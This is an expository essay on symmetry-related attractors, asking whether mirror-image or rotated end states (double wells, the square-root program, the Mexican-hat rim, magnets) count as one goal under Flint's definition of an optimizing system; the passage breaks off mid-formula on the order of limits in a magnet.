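# Symmetry-related attractors and whether equivalent end states form a single goal

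## What are symmetry-related attractors, and why ask whether they are one goal?

Symmetry-related attractors are stable end states that a symmetry of the system, such as a mirror reflection, turns into one another. The usual example is a ball rolling with friction over two identical valleys, or wells, separated by a hill. The ball comes to rest at the bottom of either the left or the right well, and the two outcomes are mirror images. Other systems have many more matching end states. In the Mexican-hat potential, a round bowl with a bump in the middle, a ball can stop anywhere on a circle. Similarly, a neural network computes the same thing under any reordering of its hidden units.

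Several accounts of goal-directed behaviour identify a system's goal with whatever state it reliably settles into, which leaves unclear how many goals such a system has. The ball has two goals if each end state is a goal, but only one if the goal is "the bottom of a well", which it can meet in either well. The choice affects what counts as failure. If someone kicks the ball out of the left well and it settles at the bottom of the right one, the kick has caused a failure only if the two end states are separate goals.

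### The ball, its states and its symmetry

*Friction Causing Unpredictability* (Oldham and Weigert, 2016) analyses a particle in two matching wells. The particle's state consists of two numbers, position and momentum. Both are needed to predict where it goes next, because a particle on the hilltop between the wells could be at rest or moving across. The state space, the set of all states the system can be in, is a plane with one axis for each number, and the system's path through this plane over time is its trajectory.

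Without friction the particle would swing back and forth forever, but friction brings nearly every trajectory to rest at the bottom of either the left well or the right well. Each of these two resting states is an attractor, a state (or, in other systems, a set of states) that nearby trajectories approach and stay near. All the starting states that lead to an attractor make up its basin of attraction. The particle can also rest balanced exactly on the hilltop, but the slightest nudge sends it down one side, so this third resting state is not an attractor.

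A slow particle that starts on the left ends on the left. A fast particle crosses the hill several times while it loses energy, and it ends on whichever side it is on when it can no longer get over. Oldham and Weigert worked this out for a simplified version in which a particle bounces between two walls, with a thin barrier in the middle, and loses a fixed fraction of its momentum at each bounce. The two basins then form alternating stripes. If each bounce removes one per cent of the momentum, two fast particles whose starting momenta differ by one per cent end up in opposite wells.

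A symmetry is a reversible transformation that leaves a specified structure unchanged. Here the transformation is the left-right reflection, which reverses the sign of both position and momentum, and the structure is the law of motion. Reflecting any possible trajectory gives another possible trajectory, so reflecting the starting state and then waiting gives the same result as waiting and then reflecting. Mathematicians call such dynamics equivariant.

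All the symmetries of a structure, together with the rule for combining them, form its symmetry group. The group of the two wells has only two members, the reflection and the transformation that changes nothing, and reflecting twice changes nothing. A state's orbit is the set of states produced by applying every member of the group to it. (Books on dynamics often use "orbit" to mean a trajectory, but it never means that here.) The orbit of the left resting state contains both resting states. The balanced state is its own mirror image, so its orbit contains only that state.

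The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) traces this use of groups back to the geometry of figures with interchangeable parts. A group sorts things into equivalence classes, whose members the entry describes as distinct but in a sense equal. Most of the difficulty in deciding whether equivalent end states form one goal comes from their being both distinct and equal. A ball at rest in the left well is not a symmetric arrangement, even though the law that brought it there is symmetric. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. The two end states taken together still have the full symmetry.

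### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

A ball has no desires, so saying it has a goal needs some justification. The most useful justification here comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020). Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from anywhere in a broad basin of attraction towards a smaller set of configurations, and continues to tend towards that set if disturbed along the way. Flint calls the smaller set the target configuration set, shortened here to "target set".

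The definition applies to a whole physical system, no part of which has to be a mind. A building crew sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint qualifies, because if a wall is taken down overnight, the crew rebuilds it. A ball in a valley also qualifies. Billiard balls in motion do not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest, and the table does not return to any small set of arrangements. A capped bottle of water does not qualify either. The water stays inside, but its possible configurations are the same at the end as at the start, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

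None of this involves wanting or intending, so the target set is the nearest thing such a system has to a goal. Other authors identify goals with attractors or end states without this qualification. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, interprets a goal as an attractor of a system that is far from equilibrium. *What does it mean to be an agent?* (2023) states that "The end state itself is the goal." The Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on cybernetics, uses a broader definition that allows a goal to be a subset of acceptable states, such as body temperatures between about 35 and 40 degrees, or a graded preference over all states.

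An obvious objection is that this counts too many things as goals. Heylighen excludes a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl, arguing that nobody would intuitively see it as goal-directed. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of simulated creatures in a digital world called Lenia, points out that this also excludes those creatures, which meet many of the classic criteria but have no explicit energy supply. *Defining optimization*, a page by researchers on the theory of agents, concedes that no formal definition has been accepted, but counts simple attractors as optimizers, though "boring" ones. The puzzle about symmetry arises for any system with matching end states, however demanding the definition of a goal. Simple systems are useful for studying it because we can follow every step.

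### A program that computes the square root of two

Flint's first example shows the puzzle, though the essay does not mention the puzzle itself. A short program finds √2 by gradient descent, which means repeatedly stepping downhill on a function. The function here is (x²−2)², which is zero when x² is 2 and positive otherwise. The program starts with an estimate of 1.0 and computes the slope there, which is 4x(x²−2). It then subtracts the slope times a step size of 0.001 from the estimate, and repeats until the slope is practically zero. On the first pass the slope is −4, so the estimate rises to 1.004. Close to √2, each pass removes 1.6 per cent of the remaining error.

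Flint is interested in how the program responds to interference while it runs. If someone overwrites the current estimate with another number, the next steps start to correct for it. The essay describes the basin as every number the computer can represent and the target set as the single configuration that holds √2.

But −√2 squared is also 2. The slope is zero at √2, −√2 and 0. It is negative for x between 0 and √2, so the estimate rises there, and positive above √2, so the estimate falls. With small steps, a run that starts at a positive x therefore approaches √2. Changing the sign of x reverses the sign of the slope but not its size, so a run that starts at a negative x approaches −√2. A run from −1 moves first to −1.004, and every later estimate is exactly the negative of the corresponding estimate in the run from 1. The graph of the function has two matching valleys with a hump between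 them, and the program is an equivariant system whose two attractors form a single orbit.

If the eight-line program starts at exactly 0, it stops on its first pass, because the slope there is zero and a zero slope is its condition for stopping. It returns 0, even though the square of its estimate should be close to 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the same predicament in the story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two equal bundles of hay because nothing favours either. Shifting the starting point by a millionth in either direction is enough to get the program moving.

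Large steps can change which root an estimate reaches. In *The Map Behind the Flow*, Hofmann (2026) solved the same example exactly in a rescaled form, and the results carry over to Flint's program. At a step size of 0.001, an estimate beyond about ±15.9 crosses zero in one step, and one beyond about ±22.4 diverges. A start at 20 jumps to −11.84 and ends at −√2, while a start at 22 crosses zero twice and ends at √2. As with the fast particle, the basins break into alternating bands far from the centre.

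The step size also determines whether there are two resting points. Above 0.125, neither root is an attractor. For step sizes just above that threshold, the estimate settles into alternating between two values on either side of one root. Above roughly 0.2, the two wells are no longer separate, and a run can move between them. The number of attractors therefore depends on the whole program, including the step size, and not just on the function (x²−2)². From here on, the step size is small and the starting values are moderate.

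### One goal or two

The easy way to fix Flint's example is to add −√2 to the target set. The definition permits this, and Flint expressly allows for valleys with several low points and trees that can grow into many shapes. The definition also permits keeping √2 as the only target and shrinking the basin to the positive numbers. In both versions the target set is smaller than the basin, and the system returns to it after a disturbance. The versions differ when a debugger changes an estimate of 1.3 to −1.3. If √2 is the only target, this change moves the system out of its basin, which is Flint's criterion for the death of an optimizing system. The new estimate is just as close to a target as the old one if both roots are in the target set.

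Hofmann's calculation makes the case for one goal look very strong by tracking u = x² instead of x. The runs from 1 and −1 then coincide, both roots become the point u = 2, and the system has one attractor. Treating each orbit as one point gives a smaller state space, which mathematicians call a quotient. Describing the program as looking for "a square root of two" in effect describes it in terms of u, which is the same for both roots, so the question of which root it found cannot come up.

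A user might want the positive root, perhaps as the length of the diagonal of a unit square. This is an ordinary thing to want. Flint introduces the program as a rough account of what happens when someone asks Python for the square root of 2, and Python returns 1.41421356237. The user would say that a program returning −1.41421356237 has a bug, and that one of its two end states is right and the other wrong, even after being told that a symmetry connects them. Yet this user and the person who thinks in terms of u agree about every trajectory the program can take, and no experiment on the program alone would settle their disagreement.

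### Three places to look for the symmetry

They differ on whether the reflection preserves something besides the dynamics. That could be the evaluation of outcomes (a score, a reward, or the judgement of whoever uses the result) or the surroundings, meaning whatever lies outside the chosen state space and affects the end state or is affected by it. Whether matching end states form a single goal depends on which of the three (dynamics, evaluation, surroundings) share the symmetry.

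Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, already treats the first two separately. *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard conditions. Let g be a symmetry, s a state and a an action. The dynamics are symmetric if, whenever action a leads from s to s′, the transformed action ga leads from gs to gs′. The evaluation is symmetric if the rewards match, R(gs, ga) = R(s, a). If both hold, the best total reward obtainable from s equals the best obtainable from gs, V*(gs) = V*(s), because every plan from s has a counterpart from gs that collects the same reward at each step.

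The argument fails if only the first condition holds. For example, if two rooms are mirror images but only the left one contains a reward, every movement in one room has a reflection in the other, yet a learner in the right-hand room is worse off. Similarly, for the user who wants the positive root, the dynamics are symmetric but the evaluation is not. The program's internal score, (x²−2)², is equal at both roots, but the user doesn't have to adopt that score.

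End states can also be equivalent when the dynamics are not symmetric. Doubling the step size whenever the estimate is negative breaks the symmetry, because negative runs then converge about twice as fast. Both roots are still end states, and they are equally good for someone who wanted any number whose square is 2.

*Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how the surroundings can break a symmetry. An agent has to reach a goal, and the state description lists only the positions of the agent and the goal. If both are rotated by 90 degrees, then on that description the rotated action ought to work just as well. In one case it does, but in another it drives the agent into an obstacle that the description left out. Chang and colleagues treat this as a failure of symmetry in the true dynamics,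 which is fair once the obstacle counts as part of the system. The omission still deserves separate treatment, because people usually decide what the system is before they look for symmetries, and leaving something out at that stage can make two end states look interchangeable when they are not.

Flint's program has surroundings of this kind once other code uses its answer. If that code squares the number, it gets 2 from either root. If it takes the real natural logarithm, √2 gives about 0.35 and −√2 gives an error.

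## How does a symmetry arrange a system's attractors and their basins?

Without solving any equations, we can use a symmetry of the dynamics to work out many precise facts about the end states, including how many copies of an attractor there are and how their basins fit together.

Take a system that moves in steps, and write f(x) for the state that follows state x. In this notation, the dynamics are equivariant under a transformation g if, for every state x,

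f(gx) = g f(x).

Langford and Rusu's *Pattern Formation in Annular Convection*, a study of fluids moving in a ring, uses the same formula for systems that change continuously, where f(x) is the velocity of the state at x. *On Entropic Characterization of Symmetry Breaking in Dynamical Systems I* (Sinha and Kooloth, 2025) gives the simple example of a particle in a double well, which moves with velocity ax − bx³, where a and b are positive. Replacing x with −x reverses the sign of both terms, so f(−x) = −f(x) and the reflection is a symmetry. The particle comes to rest at either √(a/b) or −√(a/b).

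Applying the formula twice gives f(f(gx)) = f(g f(x)) = g f(f(x)), and the same works for any number of steps, so the trajectory from gx is the transformed trajectory from x. Suppose the trajectory from x approaches an attractor A, so that its distance from A shrinks to zero. If g preserves distances, as reflections and rotations do, the trajectory from gx approaches the transformed set gA in the same way. So gA is also an attractor, and its basin is the transformed basin of A. Langford and Rusu call such copies conjugates and note that they have the same dynamic behaviour.

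The formula also implies that a perfectly balanced start, such as 0 in the square-root program, stays balanced. If gx = x, then f(x) = f(gx) = g f(x), so g also leaves the next state and every later state unchanged.

### An attractor moves completely or not at all

A symmetry g either leaves a point attractor in place or moves it somewhere else. Schenker and Swift show in *Observing the Symmetry of Attractors* that something similar holds for larger attractors with open basins, meaning that every state close enough to the attractor ends up there. If A is such an attractor, its transformed copy gA is either the same set as A or has no point in common with it.

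The proof also uses the requirement in their definition that some trajectory inside an attractor keeps returning arbitrarily close to every point of it. This requirement prevents us from counting two separate resting states as one attractor. Suppose A and gA share a point. The trajectory that keeps returning close to every point of gA comes close to the shared point, so it enters the basin of A and from then on approaches A. Since it also keeps returning close to every point of gA, all of gA must lie inside A. The same argument with A and gA exchanged shows that A lies inside gA, so the two sets are equal.

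Both cases occur in double wells. When nothing disturbs the particle, the reflection swaps its two resting states. Sinha and Kooloth also examine the forced Duffing oscillator, in which a periodic force shakes a particle in a double well. At the strength of shaking they chose, the motion is chaotic and the particle keeps crossing between the wells. The symmetry now combines the reflection with a delay of half a shaking period, since otherwise the force would push the reflected particle the wrong way. This symmetry maps the chaotic attractor onto itself. Over any finite time the particle spends longer in one well than in the other, but the shares become equal in the long run. If goals are attractors, the shaken particle has one goal that spans both wells, although the wells have the same shape as in the undisturbed case.

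The symmetries that map an attractor onto itself form its stabilizer. They may still move individual points within the attractor, as the delayed reflection does for the shaken particle.

### Basins that interleave everywhere

Some attractors do not have open basins. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of systems with several end states, describes riddled basins, in which every starting state has states from another basin arbitrarily close to it. Two basins that riddle each other are called intermingled.

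Kan (1994), in *Open sets of diffeomorphisms having two attractors*, constructed a symmetric example using a looser definition of an attractor. Under this definition, a set is an attractor if the starting states that settle onto it have positive volume, even if they fill no complete region. Each state is a point on a ring-shaped strip, with a position x around the ring and a height z between 0 and 1. Each step triples x, ignoring whole turns, and changes the height to z + cos(2πx)z(1−z)/32.

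Near the bottom edge, a step multiplies the height by about 1 + cos(2πx)/32, so the height grows at some positions and shrinks at others. Growing by 1/32 and then shrinking by 1/32 leaves 1023/1024 of the original height, so equal percentage gains and losses produce a small net loss. As x jumps chaotically around the ring, these losses add up and draw most nearby points to the bottom edge. The same happens at the top edge. A symmetry swaps the two edges by moving every point halfway round the ring and turning the strip upside down. *Intermingled basins* (Fakhari, Homburg and van Strien, 2026) uses the same symmetry when extending the example to complex numbers, where a third attractor appears.

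Kan proved that almost every starting state approaches one of the two edges, and that every patch of the strip, however small, contains a positive area of starting states that lead to each edge. If we can measure the starting state only to finite precision, we can be practically certain that the system will approach one of the edges, but we can never predict which one. We can therefore predict the outcome here only if we group the two end states together.

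Kan's two edges never touch, so copies can be separate even without open basins, but this isn't guaranteed. Alexander, Hunt and colleagues (1996) proved in *Intermingled Basins for the Triangle Map* that a certain map of the plane has three attractors with intermingled basins, arranged in a triangle. According to freshrimpsushi's mathematics blog page *Riddled Basin*, these attractors lie on three lines that are rotated copies of one another. Such lines cross, so attractors along them can share a point without being the same set. Schenker and Swift accept riddled basins as exceptions to their result but doubt that they matter much in physics, because noise destroys an attractor that has no open basin.

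### Counting the copies

When the symmetry group is finite, a short rule gives the number of attractors in an orbit:

number of copies = size of the group ÷ size of the stabilizer.

If two symmetries g and k both carry A to the same copy, then applying g and undoing k returns A to itself, so this combination belongs to the stabilizer of A. The number of symmetries that carry A to each copy therefore equals the size of the stabilizer.

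In *Symmetry Decomposition of Chaotic Dynamics*, Cvitanović and Eckhardt apply the rule to the repeating paths of a ball bouncing between three equal disks at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The triangle has six symmetries, which are three reflections, two rotations and the identity, which changes nothing. The rotations and the identity preserve a path that visits the three disks in turn, so its stabilizer has size three and the path has 6/3 = 2 versions, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. A path with no symmetry of its own has six versions.

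The symmetry group of the ordinary double well has two members, and only the one that changes nothing keeps the ball in the left well, so there are 2/1 = 2 attractors. For the shaken particle, the stabilizer has two members, so there is 2/2 = 1 attractor.

Xie (2025), in *Symmetry Transfer to Basins and Enhancement at Basin Boundaries*, describes a four-well system whose state is a point (x, y) in the plane. The x velocity is x(1−x²)/(1+x²), and the y velocity is the same function of y. Each coordinate settles at 1 or −1 depending on its starting sign, so the attractors are the four points (±1, ±1), and each attracts one quadrant. Flipping the sign of either coordinate or exchanging the two leaves the dynamics unchanged, and combining these operations gives the eight symmetries of a square. Only the exchange of x and y and the transformation that changes nothing keep the point (1, 1) in place,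 so the number of attractors related by symmetry is 8/2 = 4.

Xie's other main example is Newton's method, a standard procedure for finding where a function is zero. Each step takes the tangent to the function at the current estimate and uses the point where the tangent reaches zero as the next estimate. To find the cube roots of 1 among the complex numbers, the method replaces an estimate z with (2z³+1)/(3z²). The three roots, 1 and two complex numbers, form an equilateral triangle in the plane. Rotating an estimate by 120 degrees rotates the next one by 120 degrees, and reflecting it in the real axis reflects the next one. The triangle's symmetry group has six members, and two of them, the reflection in the real axis and the transformation that changes nothing, leave the root 1 in place, so the rule gives 6/2 = 3 roots. Because the reflection leaves every real number in place, a real estimate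 stays real and can never reach either of the complex roots.

The rule counts the attractors in one orbit, and the orbits depend on which group we choose. *Orbital stability* (2014) stresses that a system has many symmetry groups, since any smaller group inside a symmetry group is also a symmetry group, and that different groups suit different questions. With all eight symmetries of the square, the four wells form a single orbit. With only the half-turn and the transformation that changes nothing, they form two orbits, each a pair of opposite wells. Someone who counts one goal per orbit would therefore find one goal in this system using the first group and two using the second.

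Not every smaller group can be the stabilizer of an attractor. Xie gives the example of continuous maps of the plane that have all twelve symmetries of a regular hexagon. For these maps, no attractor of the kind Xie considers can have exactly the six symmetries of a triangle as its stabilizer, even though the counting rule alone would allow an orbit of 12/6 = 2 such attractors.

### Basins and their boundaries

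Xie proved that a basin has the same stabilizer as its attractor, even though the basin can be far more complicated. The proof applies to finite groups of distance-preserving symmetries and to stable attractors that are the full long-run limit of some trajectory.

A symmetry g maps an attractor A onto itself exactly when it maps the basin of A onto itself. If g maps A onto itself, then it maps the basin of A onto the basin of gA, which is the same basin. Conversely, suppose that g maps the basin onto itself, and choose a starting state x whose trajectory has all of A as its limit. The state gx is also in the basin, so the limit of its trajectory lies inside A. That limit is gA, because g maps the trajectory from x onto the trajectory from gx. Therefore gA lies inside A. The same argument with the inverse of g shows that A lies inside gA, so the two are equal.

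When we apply Flint's definition to matching end states, we can choose either one well or the whole orbit of wells as the target set. By the theorem, the basin of one well lacks exactly the symmetries that the well lacks, while the whole orbit and its combined basin both have the full symmetry of the dynamics.

The boundary of a basin can have more symmetry than the basin itself. Xie proved that the number of basins in the orbit that share the whole of that boundary equals the size of the boundary's stabilizer divided by the size of the attractor's stabilizer. In Xie's version of the double well, the basins are the left and right halves of a plane. The line between them is its own mirror image, so its stabilizer has size two. The attractor's stabilizer has size one, so 2/1 = 2 basins share the line. In the four-well system, the boundary of the upper right quadrant consists of two half-lines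 that meet at a corner. Only two symmetries preserve this boundary, and the attractor's stabilizer also has size two, so 2/2 = 1 and no other quadrant has the same complete boundary.

For the cube roots of 1, all six symmetries preserve the boundary and two of them preserve any given basin, so 6/2 = 3 basins share that boundary. Every point on it therefore has states from all three basins arbitrarily close by, which mathematicians call the Wada property. A smooth curve has only two sides, and Xie's argument shows that a boundary between three or more such basins cannot contain any smooth stretch.

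These differences affect where a small disturbance at the edge of a basin can send the system. In the four-well system, a tiny push can send a state on the positive x-axis into the upper right or lower right well, but a state can reach any of the four wells this way only from the centre. With the cube roots, a tiny push from any boundary point can lead to any of the three roots.

### Treating the copies as one

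Any equivariant system has a quotient like the one that merged the two square roots, because f(gx) = g f(x) implies that two states in the same orbit have successors in the same orbit. *Continuous symmetry reduction and return maps for high-dimensional flows* (2010) explains that we can build the quotient by choosing one point to represent each orbit.

For the cube roots of 1, we can track w = z³ instead of z. Rotating z by 120 degrees does not change w. Cubing the formula for Newton's method gives the next w, (2w+1)³/(27w²), which depends only on the current w. All three roots have w = 1, so the three attractors become one. In the four-well system, we can fold the plane along its axes and diagonals into a wedge that covers an eighth of it, and the wedge contains a single well.

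We can still tell from the quotient whether the system reaches one of the matching end states, and after how many steps, but not which one it reaches. Cvitanović and Eckhardt avoid this loss in their calculations. Whenever a trajectory crosses into a neighbouring piece of the state space, they fold it back into one chosen piece and record which symmetry relates the two pieces. Anyone with the folded trajectory, the starting piece and this record can reconstruct the original trajectory.

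Movement between copies also disappears in the quotient. In Newton's method for the cube roots of 1, some estimates rotate by 120 degrees at each step and return to their starting value after three steps. Since w is the same at all three positions, this cycle appears in the quotient as a state at rest. The cycle is unstable, so it is not an attractor, but an attractor's movement between copies can be lost in the same way.

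Letellier, Gilmore and Jones (2007), in *Peeling Bifurcations of Toroidal Chaotic Attractors*, start with a chaotic attractor that has no symmetry and build larger systems that have it as their quotient. Each larger system is symmetric under a half-turn about an axis whose position they choose. If the axis lies far outside the original attractor, the larger system has two separate copies of it, and a trajectory that starts in one stays there. When the axis moves into the attractor, the copies join and trajectories cross from one side to the other, but the attractor in the quotient doesn't change.

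A single attractor in the quotient can therefore come from two attractors that the system never moves between, or from one attractor that includes both sides. The quotient does not distinguish these cases, so deciding whether a system has one end state or two also requires knowing how the copies connect. *A class of Lorenz-type systems, their factorizations and extensions* describes the quotient of the Lorenz system, three equations famous for their chaotic behaviour, as carrying all essential information "except the symmetry". That description is too generous for counting goals.

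### End states that no symmetry connects

A system can have several attractors without any symmetry between them. Wagemakers's catalogue includes a version of the Hénon map, a two-variable system, with three attractors: a resting point, a cycle of three states and a cycle of nine. No symmetry of the dynamics could turn one into another, because a symmetry preserves the number of steps a trajectory takes to repeat.

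Attractors of the same kind can also be unrelated by symmetry. Xie applies Newton's method to the polynomial z(z−1)(z−2−i), which has roots at 0, 1 and 2+i. Each root is a resting point that attracts nearby estimates, just like the cube roots of 1, but these roots form a triangle with sides of length 1, √2 and √5. Any distance-preserving symmetry of the dynamics would have to map the set of roots onto itself. Since no two sides are equal, only the transformation that changes nothing does this. Each root is therefore alone in its orbit, and taking the quotient leaves three attractors.

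The three basins nevertheless share their entire boundary, so a common boundary does not prove that a symmetry connects the attractors. All three attractors are also roots of the same polynomial, so someone who wanted any root would be satisfied with whichever one the method found, whether or not a symmetry connects them.

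## What changes when the symmetry is continuous, as in the Mexican hat?

The counting rule above applies only to finite symmetry groups, and the end states it counts usually lie well apart. Rotations, however, can be arbitrarily small. If every rotation is a symmetry of the dynamics, a resting state away from the centre has matching copies arbitrarily close to it, and together the copies form a circle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a thin vertical stick under a load. The stick stays straight under a light load, but above a critical load the straight position becomes unstable and the stick bends, with no horizontal direction favoured over any other.

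### A circle of resting points

The Mexican hat is a simple model of such a system. Let r be the ball's distance from the centre, and let the height of the surface be

V = −r²/2 + r⁴/4.

The height depends only on the distance r from the centre, so every rotation about the centre and every reflection in a line through it is a symmetry. The outward slope is −r + r³, which is zero at r = 0 and r = 1, negative in between, and positive beyond 1. The surface therefore falls from the central bump to its lowest level on the circle r = 1, called the rim, and then rises. The rim's height is −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4, so it lies 1/4 below the top of the bump.

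The curvature of the surface in a given direction is the rate at which the slope changes, and it determines how strongly the ball returns after a small push. Across the rim, the curvature is −1 + 3r², which equals 2 at r = 1. Along the rim, the height is constant, so the curvature is 0.

As in the double well of Sinha and Kooloth, suppose that friction is heavy enough for us to ignore momentum, so that the ball's velocity equals the downhill slope. If θ is the ball's direction from the centre, then

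dr/dt = r − r³ and dθ/dt = 0.

The ball moves straight in or out and stops on the rim at the angle where it started. It rolls back if we push it outwards from radius 1 to 1.1, but if we push it five degrees along the rim, it stays at the new place because no slope pushes it back. So no single point on the rim is an attractor. The basin of each point is a single ray from the centre, which has no area, so the points don't meet even Kan's looser definition of an attractor.

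The whole circle attracts every nearby trajectory, but no smaller part of it does. For example, a ball resting at one end of an arc needs only a tiny push to leave the arc for good.

A vertical slice through the centre of the hat gives the double well V = −x²/2 + x⁴/4, with its lowest points at x = 1 and x = −1. Each has curvature 2, and the ball returns to it after any push that does not carry it over the hilltop at x = 0. On the full hat, these points have the same height and the same curvature in the radial direction, but neither is an attractor because the ball can also move around the circular valley, where no slope brings it back.

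Flint's definition allowed us to choose either one well or both as the target set. On the hat, only the whole circle, or a larger set containing it, qualifies, because the system must keep tending towards the target set after a disturbance. The easternmost point, for example, cannot be the system's target, however often the ball stops there.

Schenker and Swift's definition of an attractor, however, requires a trajectory that keeps returning close to every point of the set. A ball at rest on the rim stays there, so no trajectory does this for the whole circle, and the frictional ball on the hat has no attractor by their definition. Flint's target set does not require such a trajectory, and with noise the ball does wander around the whole circle.

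### A slight tilt

The circle of end states is fragile. Suppose we tilt the hat by adding −0.01x to its height, which slightly favours the point of the rim in the positive x direction. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* calls an asymmetry in the laws themselves explicit symmetry breaking, to distinguish it from the spontaneous kind. On the rim, the ball's direction now changes at the rate

dθ/dt ≈ −0.01 sin θ,

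where θ is its angle from the favoured point. The opposite point is still a resting place, but an unstable one, and every ball that does not start exactly on the line behind the favoured point eventually slides to it. An infinite set of end states has become one attractor, and a tilt of a billionth would have the same effect. The double well, by contrast, keeps both its attractors under a tilt of 0.01.

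The ball slides along the rim very slowly. A small displacement shrinks to about 37 per cent of its size in a time equal to one divided by the curvature. Across the rim the curvature is 2, so this takes 0.5 time units. Along the rim the tilt creates a curvature of only about 0.01, so it takes about 100. A ball that starts a quarter of the way round from the favoured point needs about 244 time units to come within ten degrees of it.

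In the first 10 time units after reaching the rim, no ball moves more than about six degrees along it. An observer who stopped watching then would conclude that the ball can rest anywhere on the rim. After 1,000 time units, even a ball that started one degree from the unstable point is within a degree of the favoured point, so an observer would report a single end state.

### Noise on the rim and in the wells

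Real systems also receive random kicks, for instance from the thermal motion of molecules. We measure their strength by a number D, defined so that the kicks alone would typically move the ball √(2Dt) in each direction after a time t. We set D = 0.05 and remove the tilt.

When a kick moves the ball off the rim, the slope pulls it back, and its distance from the rim settles at about 0.16. Nothing opposes kicks along the rim, so the typical change in angle after 10 time units is √(2 × 0.05 × 10) = 1 radian, or about 57 degrees. The ball takes an average of π²/(2D), or about 99 time units, to first reach the opposite side of the rim.

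In the double well, the ball has to climb a hill of height 1/4 to reach the other side. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews the standard formula for the time this takes and derives it from an exact expression. For a ball that starts at the bottom of the right well, the mean time to reach the bottom of the left one is

T = (1/D) ∫ e^(V(z)/D) [ ∫ e^(−V(y)/D) dy ] dz,

where z runs from −1 to 1 and y runs from z upwards. When D is small, almost all of this comes from values of z near the hilltop and values of y near the bottom of the right well. Near the hilltop, V is about −z²/2, so the first factor is a bell curve with area √(2πD). Near the bottom, V is about −1/4 + (y−1)², which gives a bell curve with area √(πD), multiplied by e^(1/(4D)). Combining these gives

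T ≈ √2 π e^(1/(4D)).

The height of the hill divided by D is 0.25/0.05 = 5, so the ball takes about √2 π e⁵ ≈ 4.44 × 148 ≈ 660 time units to change wells. This approximation is rough at this noise level, and numerical integration gives about 730. *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) considers the time to reach the hilltop, which is half as long because a ball at the top is as likely to fall back as to cross.

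We cannot use the formula for motion around the rim. It divides by the square root of the curvature at the starting point, and the curvature along the rim is zero. As Berglund and Gentz (2008), in *The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles*, point out, a curvature of zero makes the formula predict a time of either zero or infinity. The times on the rim come from unopposed spreading, and they respond to a change in noise quite differently:

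| Mean or typical time | D = 0.05 | D = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle on the rim changes by about a radian | 10 | 20 |
| Ball first reaches the opposite side of the rim | 99 | 197 |
| Ball changes wells (Kramers formula) | 660 | 98,000 |

Halving the noise doubles the times on the rim but multiplies the time between wells by about 150.

The number of attractors an observer finds therefore depends on how long they watch. A ball in the double well has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of changing wells within 10 time units, so the system seems to have two separate end states. Over 10,000 time units, the ball changes wells about fifteen times, and the natural description is a single end state that includes both wells, as for the shaken particle. On the rim, a single end state becomes the natural description much sooner.

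Noise can also hide a tilt. According to Berglund, the share of time the ball spends near each point in the long run is proportional to e^(−V/D). With a tilt of 0.01 and D = 0.05, the ball spends only about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as long near the favoured point as near the opposite one. Without noise, the tilted hat has one point attractor, but at this level of noise the ball still visits the whole rim.

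### Symmetric odds and an asymmetric outcome

Suppose we release a thousand balls from the centre of the untilted hat and let faint noise dislodge them. Each direction is equally likely, so the balls end up spread roughly evenly around the rim. Yet each ball stops in one direction, although the law of motion favours none. The probabilities keep the full symmetry of the law, and spontaneous symmetry breaking occurs only in the individual outcomes.

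Definitions of spontaneous symmetry breaking differ on whether the state or the attractor must lack the full symmetry. Sinha and Kooloth require the attractor's stabilizer to be smaller than the full symmetry group. Each well of the double well meets this condition, but the rim of the Mexican hat does not, because every rotation and reflection maps the rim onto itself. By their definition, then, the best-known picture of spontaneous symmetry breaking is not an example of it. The definition in the *Stanford Encyclopedia* requires only solutions that lack the symmetry of the equations, and a ball at rest anywhere on the rim is such a solution. This difference matters for goals because a ball on the rim can break the symmetry even though its target set does not.

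With noise, the asymmetry of a single ball is also temporary. The long-run shares e^(−V/D) are equal at matching points, so the ball eventually spends equal time in every direction and in both wells. The choice lasts longer in larger systems because waiting times grow with system size.

When N balls are held tightly together and each receives its own random kicks, the kicks mostly cancel, and the group moves like one ball with noise D/N. On the rim, the time to drift by a radian grows from 10 to 10N. In the double well, the time to change wells is about 4.44 × e^(5N), which is 98,000 for two balls and more than 10²² for ten. Both times are finite for every finite N, so only an infinite system stays in one end state forever.

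Small magnetic grains show the same effect. A grain a few nanometres wide usually has two opposite preferred directions of magnetisation, separated by an energy barrier proportional to the grain's volume. The mean time between reversals is roughly a nanosecond multiplied by e^(barrier ÷ thermal energy). If the barrier is 5 times the thermal energy, the grain reverses about every 150 nanoseconds. A grain of the same material and shape but twice the width has eight times the volume, so the exponent is 40 and the grain reverses about every seven years. Over a one-second measurement, the smaller grain's magnetisation averages to zero, while the larger grain's keeps the same direction.

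### A magnet and the order of two limits

A magnet also shows why large systems are so sensitive to a tilt. Beekman, Rademaker and van Wezel (2019), in *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking*, describe N small bar magnets, each of strength s, whose energy is lowest when neighbours point the same way. Turning them all together doesn't change the energy, so in thermal equilibrium every overall direction is equally likely. The average magnetisation is therefore zero at any temperature, which, taken literally, would mean that no magnet has a north pole.

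The solution is to add a weak magnetic field of strength h, which acts as a tilt. For N balls on the rim, with a tilt of 0.01 and noise D/N, the favoured direction is e^(0.4N) times as likely as the opposite one. This ratio is about 1.5 for one ball and nearly 500 million for fifty. If the tilt is a million times weaker, fifty million balls give the same ratio. Beekman and colleagues note that the energy needed to select one state shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

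They express this with two limits. Let M be the average magnetisation, at a temperature low enough for the small magnets to stay aligned. If we first remove the field and then make the magnet infinitely large,

lim(N→∞) lim(h→0) M/N = 0,

because without a field the average is zero at every size. If we first make the magnet infinitely large and then remove the field,

lim(h→0) lim(N→∞) M/N = s,

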